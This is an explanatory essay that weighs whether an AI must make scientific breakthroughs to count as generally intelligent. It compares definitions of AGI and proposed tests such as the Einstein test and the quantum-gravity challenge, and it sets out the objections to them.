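# Must an AI make scientific breakthroughs to count as generally intelligent?

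## What is general intelligence, and whose ability sets the standard?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with broad, human-level cognitive ability. Researchers and companies disagree on how broad the ability must be and which people the AI must match. One popular proposal is to withhold the label until an AI makes a scientific breakthrough. In the best-known version, the Einstein test, an AI that has read only older physics must arrive at relativity on its own. This test relies on a knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing written enters a model's training data. Other versions require a result that no human has found, such as a theory of quantum gravity. Critics object that almost no human could pass such tests.

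In 2026, one AI model was called generally intelligent without having discovered anything, while another was denied the label despite proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, noted that neither man gave a definition or a test. Within days OpenAI also disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A different and more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra, the model Brockman and Huang had in mind, translated it into formal language and verified it.

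*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), lists the Navier–Stokes proof and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among recent AI feats, but still describes current models as "not yet general enough". By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. According to Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, they based their argument on the ability of language models at the time to do things nobody had directly trained them to do, rather than on scientific discoveries.

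Early definitions of "artificial general intelligence" differ on whether human ability sets the standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take over wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term for a book Ben Goertzel was editing. Without comparing them to humans, the book described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems that were unknown when the systems were built. Goertzel still thinks the human standard is unnecessary, and told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

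### Breadth, height and comparison group

A usable definition of general intelligence must specify how many kinds of task the system must handle (breadth), how well it must handle them (height), and whose performance sets the standard (the comparison group). People often confuse breadth with height. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

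A level of ability means little without a comparison group. A strong club chess player beats nearly every adult but loses to nearly every grandmaster, so whether the player is "better than 99 per cent" depends on who is in the sample. "Human-level AI" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean AI that matches a typical adult, an expert in each field, the best individual who ever worked in each field, or humanity as a whole, with its institutions and libraries. Requiring a scientific breakthrough is mostly a choice of comparison group, though advocates of the requirement seldom present it that way.

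*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) holds that "human-level intelligence" has no fixed meaning because people differ too much in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools. This is a good objection to the phrase alone, but a weaker one to a definition that specifies the people and tasks used for comparison. The paper also argues that humans are not general either, since their competence reflects the narrow range of tasks their surroundings and culture have set them. That counts against requiring a machine to be good at every conceivable problem, but it does little to undermine a definition that covers only the tasks people care about.

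Breadth needs separate attention in AI because AI ability is uneven. A system can do very well on some tasks and fail at others that people find easier, a pattern often called jagged intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores models on ten cognitive domains, also found a highly uneven profile. One impressive performance by a person is a fair guide to what else they can do. Someone who can follow a graduate course in mathematics, for example, can almost certainly plan a shopping trip. This kind of inference is much less safe for a machine, and much of the argument over breakthrough tests concerns this inference.

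### Where the main definitions set the bar

OpenAI's charter, which the evaluation group METR dates to April 2018, defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *Google just rewrote the rules for AGI*. The charter doesn't state which humans the system must outperform, although the natural reading is the people who now do the jobs. This is a demanding standard, because an AI that only equalled the average accountant at accountancy would fall short. But the definition covers only "most" work, and few people earn a living by finding new laws of nature, so a system could be hopeless at that and still qualify.

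Legg and Brockman evidently disagree about what Astra can do as well as about what AGI means. Legg doubts that Astra meets even OpenAI's own standard, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a *Financial Times* interview.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, separates the dimensions most clearly, using a grid. One axis distinguishes narrow systems from general ones, which must cover a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A general system needs neither a body nor consciousness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) stresses that the grid rates what a system accomplishes and ignores the process behind it. The other axis rates performance. Level 0 is no AI, and Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. From Level 2, the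 comparison is with skilled adults, meaning those who have the relevant skill at all: "Competent" is at least their median, "Expert" at least their 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at least their 99th. A Level 5 system outperforms every human.

Each level of the grid has one cell for narrow systems and one for general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with Deep Blue, the chess computer, and AlphaGo, the Go program, as narrow systems at Level 4, and leaves the general cell at that level empty. The word AGI applies to every general system from Level 1 up. *AGI Defined* reported at the time that Morris and colleagues rated the large models of 2023 "emerging AGI", so on this grid a system can be a kind of AGI while performing no better than a novice.

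The level at which a breakthrough falls depends on the size of the discovery. If physics research is one of the tasks, the skilled adults are physicists, and the median physicist publishes new results, so a modest discovery belongs around Level 2. If there were 100,000 physicists, the top one per cent would be 1,000 people, and hardly any of them would ever produce a theory as important as relativity. Requiring a discovery of that importance therefore sets the standard above the Level 4 threshold and close to Level 5.

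Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, chose a different comparison group. They propose to test an AI on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare its results with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Such a scale would barely register a breakthrough, since a sample of a few thousand adults will probably contain nobody who has made one. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. Creativity is also not one of the ten faculties. They doubt that anyone can isolate and score it objectively, so they measure related abilities such as cognitive flexibility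 instead.

In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg described a scale that runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Under these definitions, an AI must be capable of scientific breakthroughs to count as full AGI, but not to count as minimal AGI.

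In an interview that CMSWire published, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis reserved the term AGI for a machine with all the mental abilities that people have. He stressed the word "all", which includes the highest levels of those abilities. The Einstein test uses the same standard, the best that any human mind has done. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), Legg and Hassabis direct the institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with James Manyika of Google, and its launch essay also refers to all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. But DeepMind, and Legg himself, have also used the term for a much lower level of ability. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, use AGI for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is the "Competent" level of the grid.

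### Superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), the level above AGI, is AI that outperforms the best humans, or groups of experts, across nearly all cognitive tasks. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, places both on a continuum of general intelligence. The longer report by Genewein and colleagues takes the idea from the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Such a measure has no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence, and solving one hard problem would hardly change an agent's score.

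For practical purposes, the report requires a superintelligence to exceed large collectives of human experts in virtually every domain. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The AI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The date keeps the standard from rising as tools improve. Without it, the experts could in principle build a superintelligence first and use it to solve the problem. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would fall between the report's definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

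The Einstein test does not quite measure superintelligence by this definition, although its critics often say it does. Relativity was largely the work of one physicist, so an AI that matched it would have shown the ability of an extraordinary individual in one field. That is far above the median human but well short of a whole research community in every field. The critics have a better case under the top level of the 2023 grid, which compares AI with individual people.

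| Definition | Breadth | Height and comparison group | Where an Einstein-sized breakthrough falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans; which ones is unstated | Not required |
| Levels of AGI | Wide range of cognitive tasks | Percentiles of skilled adults | Near Level 5 |
| AGI in Genewein and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Median human | Far above the bar |
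| Legg's minimal AGI | Tasks people can typically do | Typical person | Above the bar |
| Legg's full AGI | Whole range of human cognition | The most exceptional people | Part of the requirement |
| Hassabis's AGI | All human cognitive capabilities | The highest human levels | Part of the requirement |
| Superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all domains | Large collectives of experts | Below the bar |

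### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Calling a breakthrough a test of AGI can mean that it is necessary, so no AI qualifies without making one, or that it is sufficient, so any AI that makes one qualifies. For example, swimming the English Channel unaided is sufficient to show that a person can swim, but it is not necessary, since millions of swimmers could never do it. Being able to keep one's head above water is necessary but not sufficient, because a person can float without being able to move through the water.

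If a breakthrough is necessary for general intelligence, an AI that cannot make one is not an AGI, however well it does everything else. It is a separate claim that a breakthrough is sufficient, which would make an AI an AGI even if it did everything else badly. Legg's full AGI requires the ability to produce new theories, but that ability is not sufficient because full AGI also requires the rest of human cognition. Minimal AGI does not require it. Swimming the Channel proves that a person can swim because swimming is a single skill and the crossing exercises it. A breakthrough does not prove general intelligence in the same way, because general intelligence is by definition many skills, and a machine can be astonishingly good at one while lacking others.

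The word "make" is also ambiguous. Legg and Hassabis define AGI by what a system can do, whereas a breakthrough test measures what it has done. An AI that has made no discoveries may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but never have had a suitable problem, enough computing time or the necessary experimental data.

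## What do the breakthrough tests ask an AI to do?

Long before electronic computers existed, people doubted that machines could originate anything. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing included her remark among nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. He also considered a variant, that a machine can "never do anything really new", and replied in part that machines often surprised him.

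A single original product, however small, would answer Lovelace's objection, but breakthrough tests demand far more. Unlike Turing's own test, they require originality. A machine passes Turing's test if an interrogator exchanging typed messages with it cannot reliably tell it from a person, and a person can hold such a conversation without being original.

Breakthrough tests require an AI either to rediscover a known result that has been withheld from it or to discover something no human has found. Rediscoveries are easier to mark because the judges know the answer, but they have to keep it from the AI. Judges of a new discovery don't have to hide anything, but they have no known answer to check the AI's result against.

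### Hassabis's versions of the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has described the Einstein test on several occasions, and the details have changed. In January 2025 he told an interviewer that his benchmark for AGI had always been whether a system could invent its own scientific hypotheses. He asked whether an AI could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. He described the test again that September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he suggested giving a modern system a knowledge cutoff of 1901 and seeing whether it could produce special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. If it could, he said, "perhaps we're nearing an AGI".

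Hassabis made a stronger claim on 17 February 2026 at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, when the moderator asked which capability would make him say "That's AGI!" According to the institute's transcript, *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), he proposed a knowledge cutoff of "say 1911" and asked whether the system could then come up with general relativity, which dates from 1915 (given as 1950 in the transcript). He called this "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system". Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) places almost the same remarks at the AI summit in New Delhi that week, so he may have made them twice.

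The two cutoffs set quite different problems. Special relativity assumes that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone in uniform motion, which implies that measurements of time and length depend on how the observer moves. A model with a 1901 cutoff could read James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and reports of the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists supposed light to travel in. It could not read Hendrik Lorentz's 1904 paper, which contained nearly the same equations as Einstein's. Einstein later said he had not known of that paper either.

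General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. By 1911 Einstein had published much of the groundwork, including special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. That year he also predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, though by only half the amount that the finished theory gives. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century, but Einstein began to apply it to gravity only in 1912, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. A model with a 1911 cutoff would be completing a project that Einstein had already begun, and it could draw on his papers. It would have more to work from if the cutoff fell after his 1911 paper on starlight.

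### Inventing a game and posing a conjecture

At the All-In Summit, Hassabis paired the relativity test with one about games. AlphaGo had beaten a world champion at Go about ten years earlier, and its 37th move in the second game was part of a strategy that, he said, nobody had seen before. That strategy casts some doubt on Lovelace's objection that machines can't originate anything. But Hassabis wants an AI to invent a whole game "as elegant, as satisfying, as aesthetically beautiful as Go". Players would need years to find out whether such a game stayed interesting.

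He also wants an AI to pose scientific questions, not only answer them. At the summit he said that AI could perhaps prove a conjecture it was given but could not come up with a new one. In Davos in January 2026, he said that solving an equation or a conjecture was not enough and that the conjectures themselves had to be groundbreaking (heise online, *Google DeepMind CEO*). By this standard, even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count, because Bernhard Riemann posed the problem himself. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a proof in November 2026, 167 years after he posed it.

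How hard the requirement is depends mostly on what "groundbreaking" means. If any new hypothesis counted, the requirement would be modest, because graduate students form new hypotheses all the time, and most of these are wrong or trivial. If the hypothesis had to be as fruitful as Riemann's, an AI would have to meet a standard that only a few dozen mathematicians have met.

The demand for original questions also complicates the relativity test. Part of Einstein's achievement was to see which puzzles in the physics of his day mattered. Hassabis doesn't say in his short descriptions whether the testers would point the AI to those puzzles or let it find them in the literature. The test would measure the ability to recognise a problem, as well as solve it, only if the AI had to find the puzzles itself.

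### A protocol for the Einstein test

David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld set out a procedure for the test in the May 2026 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. They propose it as a test of whether AI can generate transformative science, such as relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics, not as a definition of AGI. Three of the five had used the name more than a year earlier in a preprint, *The Einstein Test* (2025). They argued there that an AI able to reproduce such discoveries would at least match some of the greatest minds in history, and that this would be a strong signal of superintelligence.

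In the 2026 protocol, the builders first submit the system's architecture, specification and training procedure to a testing team. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen. Because the committee chooses after the builders submit, they have little chance to tune the design to that breakthrough.

The committee next assembles a dataset of all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and nothing later. The system can train on this dataset and consult it during the test, and the testers make sure it has learned from nothing else. A system with a real or simulated body may also need a simulation of the physical world, which the committee would have to supply. Current chatbots could not take the test as they are, because their training data include many explanations of relativity. Their makers would have to use the same methods to train new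 models from scratch on the committee's dataset alone.

The testing team then gives the system some initial guidance about the problems that scientists of the time could not solve. Benrimoh and his co-authors warn that the guidance must not single out facts whose importance became clear only in hindsight. Their own example of special relativity shows how hard this is. They suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, but nobody had observed it in 1905. It was a consequence of the new theory, and experimenters first confirmed it in 1938. A system told to explain it would learn at the outset that time does not pass at the same rate for everyone, which is one of the theory's most surprising conclusions. Their other suggestion, to ask about the behaviour of light and electromagnetic waves, reveals much less about the theory.

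During the test, a team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for the result of an experiment that scientists of the period had done or could have done, the team supplies the data. For example, if it asks whether the speed of light varies with the direction of the Earth's motion, the experts could give it Michelson and Morley's measurements. If it asks them to fly atomic clocks around the world, as physicists did in 1971 to measure time dilation, they would reply that the experiment is not feasible. The system may then design its own approach, and the team must make sure someone carries out the experiment.

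This step brings the test closer to real science, in which a theorist can ask for new evidence. It also creates another route for leakage, in which later knowledge reaches a model that isn't supposed to have it. The experts know what was later discovered, and even the speed or detail of their replies could show the system that it is getting closer to the answer.

The run stops when the system says it has succeeded, gives a wrong answer or says it cannot find an answer. The testers then verify the answer formally and compare it with the historical breakthrough. The answer passes if it is formally equivalent to the original or supersedes it, so a system that looked for special relativity and found general relativity would also pass.

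Benrimoh and his co-authors consider this criterion clear and falsifiable because the system either reproduces the breakthrough or does not. Some cases would be harder to settle. In 1905 Henri Poincaré independently arrived at the same equations as Einstein for relating one observer's measurements to another's, but he kept the ether that Einstein discarded. An AI that did the same would pass if judges compared only the equations, but might fail if they looked for Einstein's new conception of time. Evolution by natural selection would be hard to judge because Charles Darwin presented it as a long argument from evidence, with no equations, and it is unclear what a formally equivalent argument would be.

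The five deliberately give no exact technical specifications. They want historians of science, AI experts and leading figures in each discipline to agree on these, and they leave a good deal for them to decide:

- how much time and what resources the system gets
- how to choose the experts and the breakthroughs
- how to assemble the older knowledge and keep later information out of it
- how to determine whether an answer reproduces the discovery
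- how many breakthroughs, and of what kinds, a system must reproduce to pass the test as a whole

They expect dataset contamination to be a significant challenge, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that researchers who tried to build such models in 2026 soon ran into it. The lack of a time limit also matters. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first ideas about gravity to the finished theory. A system that tried millions of candidate theories over a much longer run might eventually reach the same theory, but by a method that has little in common with his.

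A test can avoid the need for a historical library by using a recent discovery instead. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a new discovery that should not be in its training data. He would watch whether it begins to ask the right questions, as the equivalent of "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed" would. Benrimoh and his co-authors mention a result of roughly this kind, in which an AI system given only introductory information proposed a microbiology hypothesis that agreed with findings human researchers had not yet published. Such a test takes far fewer resources than training a model on old texts, but the model starts with all of modern science, and the discovery may be only a small step beyond that.

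Benrimoh and his co-authors also outline a new-discovery test, in which a system would receive all current knowledge and try to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. Ideally, the system would already have passed the historical test. They expect the new-discovery test to need substantially more time and resources, and they treat success on the historical test as a possible sign of success on the new one.

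### Altman, Deutsch and quantum gravity

The best-known new-discovery test came out of a conversation in Berlin on 24 September 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was visiting the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. According to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, which draws on a Business Insider report, Mathias Döpfner of Axel Springer asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity* by the physicist David Deutsch. Döpfner then surprised Altman by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford. Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has long argued that brute-force training alone cannot produce a mind, because real intelligence creates knowledge.

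Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years GPT-8, a future OpenAI model, "figured out quantum gravity and could tell you its story", including how it solved the problem, what it was thinking about and "why it decided to work on that" (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*). Altman added that the result would still look like the output of a language model, but that the solution would be real. Deutsch agreed that this would count as general intelligence, replying, "I think it would, yes" (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). SlashGear also treats the achievement as a possible sign of consciousness, but the exchange it reports is about general intelligence.

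The requirement to explain the choice of problem fits Deutsch's view of intelligence. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story. In his view, human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and science begins when someone sees a problem, guesses at explanations and then criticises and tests them. He also denies that anyone can test for AGI the way engineers test software. His answer to Altman is therefore better read as a judgement about one imagined case than as support for a standard benchmark.

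Taken strictly, the condition about choice would exclude the most obvious version of the test. If a physicist asked GPT-8 to solve quantum gravity and it returned a correct theory, the physicist would have chosen the problem. The model would need enough freedom to choose this problem over others. Its account of its reasons would also need checking, since a language model can write a plausible one whether or not it is true. Records of its failed attempts and changes of direction would be better evidence than an account written afterwards.

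Checking the physics would be harder still. General relativity describes gravity, and quantum theory describes the other three fundamental forces, but physicists have no accepted theory that covers all four. They have candidates, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, and VentureBeat counts another "candidate framework for quantizing gravity" among the results that AI systems helped to produce in November 2026. But it is hard to find out which candidate, if any, is right, because physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong at energies around a million billion times greater than the largest particle accelerator can reach. Einstein, by contrast, could immediately check his theory in 1915 against a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Altman assumes in his example that the solution is correct, but real judges might argue about that for decades.

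Two years earlier, Altman had already used new physics as a standard for a different level of AI, superintelligence. The Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way* dates his talk at the Cambridge Union to 1 November 2023. The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* reports that someone asked him whether ever larger language models would lead to AGI. He thought that they would probably need another breakthrough. He then said "Let's use the word superintelligence now" and said that a system that couldn't discover novel physics would not count as one.

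In Cambridge, Altman treated discovering new physics as necessary for superintelligence. In Berlin, he asked whether it would be enough for AGI if a system solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so. These positions are compatible, because a feat required for superintelligence could be more than enough for AGI. Neither implies that a system must discover new physics to count as AGI. His expectations of language models changed more. In 2023 he doubted that training a model to copy human text would ever lead to new physics, but in 2025 he imagined a solution to quantum gravity that still looked like a language model's output.

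### Matching one person or exceeding everyone

To rediscover relativity, an AI would have to match Einstein in one field, with part of his own work to build on if the cutoff was 1911. New-discovery tests require an AI to do something that nobody has done. Novelty alone is a weak requirement, since a doctoral student whose thesis contains a new result meets it, often because nobody else had tried the problem. The standard rises with the number of able people who have worked on the problem and the time they have spent on it. Read literally, Altman's 2023 phrase "novel physics" would cover thousands of ordinary papers a year. Physicists have worked on quantum gravity for about a century without solving it, so an AI that solved it would have outdone a whole research community on that problem.

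Even solving quantum gravity would not put the AI beyond what a human could do. If a physicist solved it next year, they would also have outdone the entire field, and nobody would call them superintelligent. Einstein was in much the same position in November 1915, when general relativity was new. Solving quantum gravity might be no harder than what he did, but nobody can be sure that a human will manage it, just as nobody in 1915 could be sure that a human would discover general relativity.

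| Version | Has a person done it? | What passing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Special relativity from a 1901 cutoff | Yes, Einstein in 1905 | Matching one exceptional person |
| General relativity from a 1911 cutoff | Yes, Einstein in 1915 | Matching one exceptional person, partly with his own earlier work |
| A game as good as Go | Yes, but nobody knows who | Matching an unknown inventor and centuries of players |
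| A groundbreaking conjecture | People have posed others like it | Matching a small number of exceptional people |
| ACM protocol, one breakthrough | Yes | Matching the discoverer or discoverers |
| ACM protocol, breakthroughs in several fields | Yes, but no one person has made them all | Exceeding the range of any individual |
| ACM protocol, forward-looking version | No | Exceeding everyone who has worked on the problem |
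| Novel physics, as Altman put it in 2023 | No | Anything from a routine new result to a historic one |
| Quantum gravity, with the story of its discovery | No | Exceeding about a century of physicists on one problem |

The ACM protocol has no fixed place in this comparison, because Benrimoh and his co-authors have not settled how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. If relativity alone were enough, the system would have to match Einstein. If it also had to find evolution and quantum mechanics, it would have to match Darwin and several founders of quantum theory as well. The test could therefore demand more than any one person has achieved, even though people have already made every breakthrough in it.

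## Must a general intelligence be able to make a scientific breakthrough?

The most common objection to breakthrough tests is that nearly everyone would fail them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary adults are generally intelligent.
2. Almost none of them could make a discovery as important as relativity.
3. So a generally intelligent being need not be able to make such a discovery.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and would follow even if only one generally intelligent adult were unable to do what Einstein did. Anyone who wants to keep the requirement has to reject a premise or explain why a machine should meet a condition that people don't have to meet. Rejecting the first premise doesn't help much. If no human is generally intelligent, as some people think, then Einstein wasn't either, and matching him wouldn't show that an AI is.

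### Turing's poet and the three tiers

Alan Turing applied the same standard to people and machines when he answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He noted that machines often surprised him, and he asked who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from what his teachers planted in him, or from well-known general principles. Perhaps no person has ever done anything new in the sense of owing nothing to earlier teaching, and a machine may be able to do what people do if "new" means something weaker.

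Turing did not expect the candidates in his test to be geniuses. In a sample conversation, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and the candidate declines: "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Turing later compares minds to an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but in a pile above a critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are "subcritical", since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a small proportion of minds, one idea can grow into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made to do this, but he didn't make it a condition of thinking.

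Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks addressed this question in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Johnson, who wrote the University of California San Diego's account of their work, they argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, human-like thinking or superhuman abilities. They sort the evidence for it into three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next, expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs belong to the "superhuman" tier, which few people reach. They conclude that current language models meet the first two tiers and already count as AGI.

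"Superhuman" is an inaccurate label for something humans have done, but the tiers show how little evidence of general intelligence we normally ask for. Most of us decide a new neighbour is generally intelligent after one conversation. Chen and his co-authors suspect that commercial aims have distorted the standard for machines. An executive who wants revolutionary discoveries, perfect reliability and instant learning may be describing a profitable product rather than an intelligent one.

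Their informal definition is less clear than their tiers. As quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, it covers a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks "that a human can do", but it doesn't specify which humans. If any human counts, the tasks include discovering relativity, and a machine that can't do that could qualify only because of the word "almost". In the comments below the article, Daniel Story found the definition loose in a similar way, because it refers to human abilities while the four dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans.

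Most of the published criticism concerns whether language models qualify and does not address the argument about breakthroughs. Will Conner, another commenter, suggested that a general intelligence must carry knowledge from one domain to another and form new goals when its situation changes. Ordinary adults do both every day, so a critic can agree with Conner that language models fall short without requiring them to discover new physics. The blog post *Turing cycles* rejects the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities and that the answer is both yes and no.

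The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more troublesome objection in the same comments. An enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible message could produce a perfect conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin concludes that we should consider how something produces its answers as well as the answers themselves. We know that a neighbour's answers come from a human brain, but we have no similar knowledge about a computer, so the same conversation is weaker evidence that the computer is intelligent. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a neighbour, but it doesn't show that the extra evidence has to be a scientific breakthrough.

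Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, goes further. Engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without supposing intelligence. Before calling a system generally intelligent, Vannacci would want evidence that its mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. A breakthrough would not provide that evidence, because the same mechanism would have produced it. The standard could also rule out people. If neuroscientists one day fully explained how brains produce speech and thought, it is hard to see why humans would still count as intelligent if machines did not.

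### What brains have done

Demis Hassabis defends the breakthrough requirement by pointing to the human brain, which he calls the only existence proof we have that general intelligence is possible (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). Minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method, telescopes and jets, and the same brain architecture produced all the great artists, scientists and philosophers. He says we "won't really know for sure" that a system is fully general until it matches everything we know that architecture can do. He would want to see several inventions or discoveries before considering a system a candidate, and would then want it tested exhaustively for gaps.

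If human brains are an existence proof of general intelligence, the brain of a hunter-gatherer who never heard of physics is as good an example as Einstein's. No single person has done everything that people have done, so a machine that matched all human achievements would exceed every individual human.

Hassabis partly concedes this when he says that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he puts more weight on the brain's potential to learn almost anything. But an AI could show that potential by learning physics, law and carpentry to a professional level, as different people do, without contributing anything new to physics.

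His remark about knowing for sure is easier to defend, because it concerns evidence. We can infer less from one success about a machine's other abilities than about a person's, so we have to test more of the machine's abilities, including its ability to learn unfamiliar subjects. Success in a breakthrough test would be useful evidence, but this argument doesn't make it a requirement for general intelligence.

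### Deutsch on explanations

David Deutsch rejects the second premise, at least as most people understand it. He thinks that nearly everyone has the ability that produces scientific theories and uses it from early childhood. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, he says that the ability to create new explanations sets human brains apart and is "qualitatively different" from everything else computer programs do.

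Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, sees this ability even in learning to light a fire. A child sees an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood, gather dry kindling and put it in the groove. To copy the adult in a different place, with different wood, the child has to guess what each action is for. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also has to criticise and correct them. Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, thinks that scientists do the same when they invent and test theories, except that other people notice because the explanation is new to everyone.

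The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts part of this account. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker says that children learn to talk by working out why people around them make the noises they do. He thinks this is why a child needs only about three years of language, while GPT-4 needed the equivalent of 30,000 years. Deutsch replies, "Yes, they're forming explanations." But Pinker doubts that general intelligence is a coherent idea, because any mechanism will solve some problems well and others badly.

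In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel questioned whether everyone who can form explanations at the age of three could also do physics. He said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, people differ in their "software", by which he means knowledge, interests and culture. He has a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Deutsch thinks nothing in the friend's brain prevents it, and said his own relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak once they had to emigrate.

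Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which is hard to explain if ability depends mostly on culture and choice. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might produce the similarity. This is possible, but he doesn't identify the feature, and the twin studies agree with other evidence that genes contribute to differences in ability. He could still accept that people differ in speed and memory from birth and keep his more basic claim that the slowest of them can, in principle, understand anything the fastest can.

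When Deutsch says that almost anybody could discover relativity "in principle", he means that no idea is permanently out of their reach. This is compatible with the second premise, which is that almost nobody would manage it in a lifetime, even if they tried. If AGI requires only the ability Deutsch describes, an AI might have it and still fail every breakthrough test that anyone gave it.

Deutsch believes that early humans could think creatively, since they could learn language and complex skills. Yet almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years, and in a typical generation nobody invented anything. He blames cultures that trained children to fear novelty, while other writers put more weight on small, scattered populations that lost skills as easily as they gained them. On either explanation, everyone in almost any generation would have failed a test that required a new idea,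 although they had the same mental potential as Einstein.

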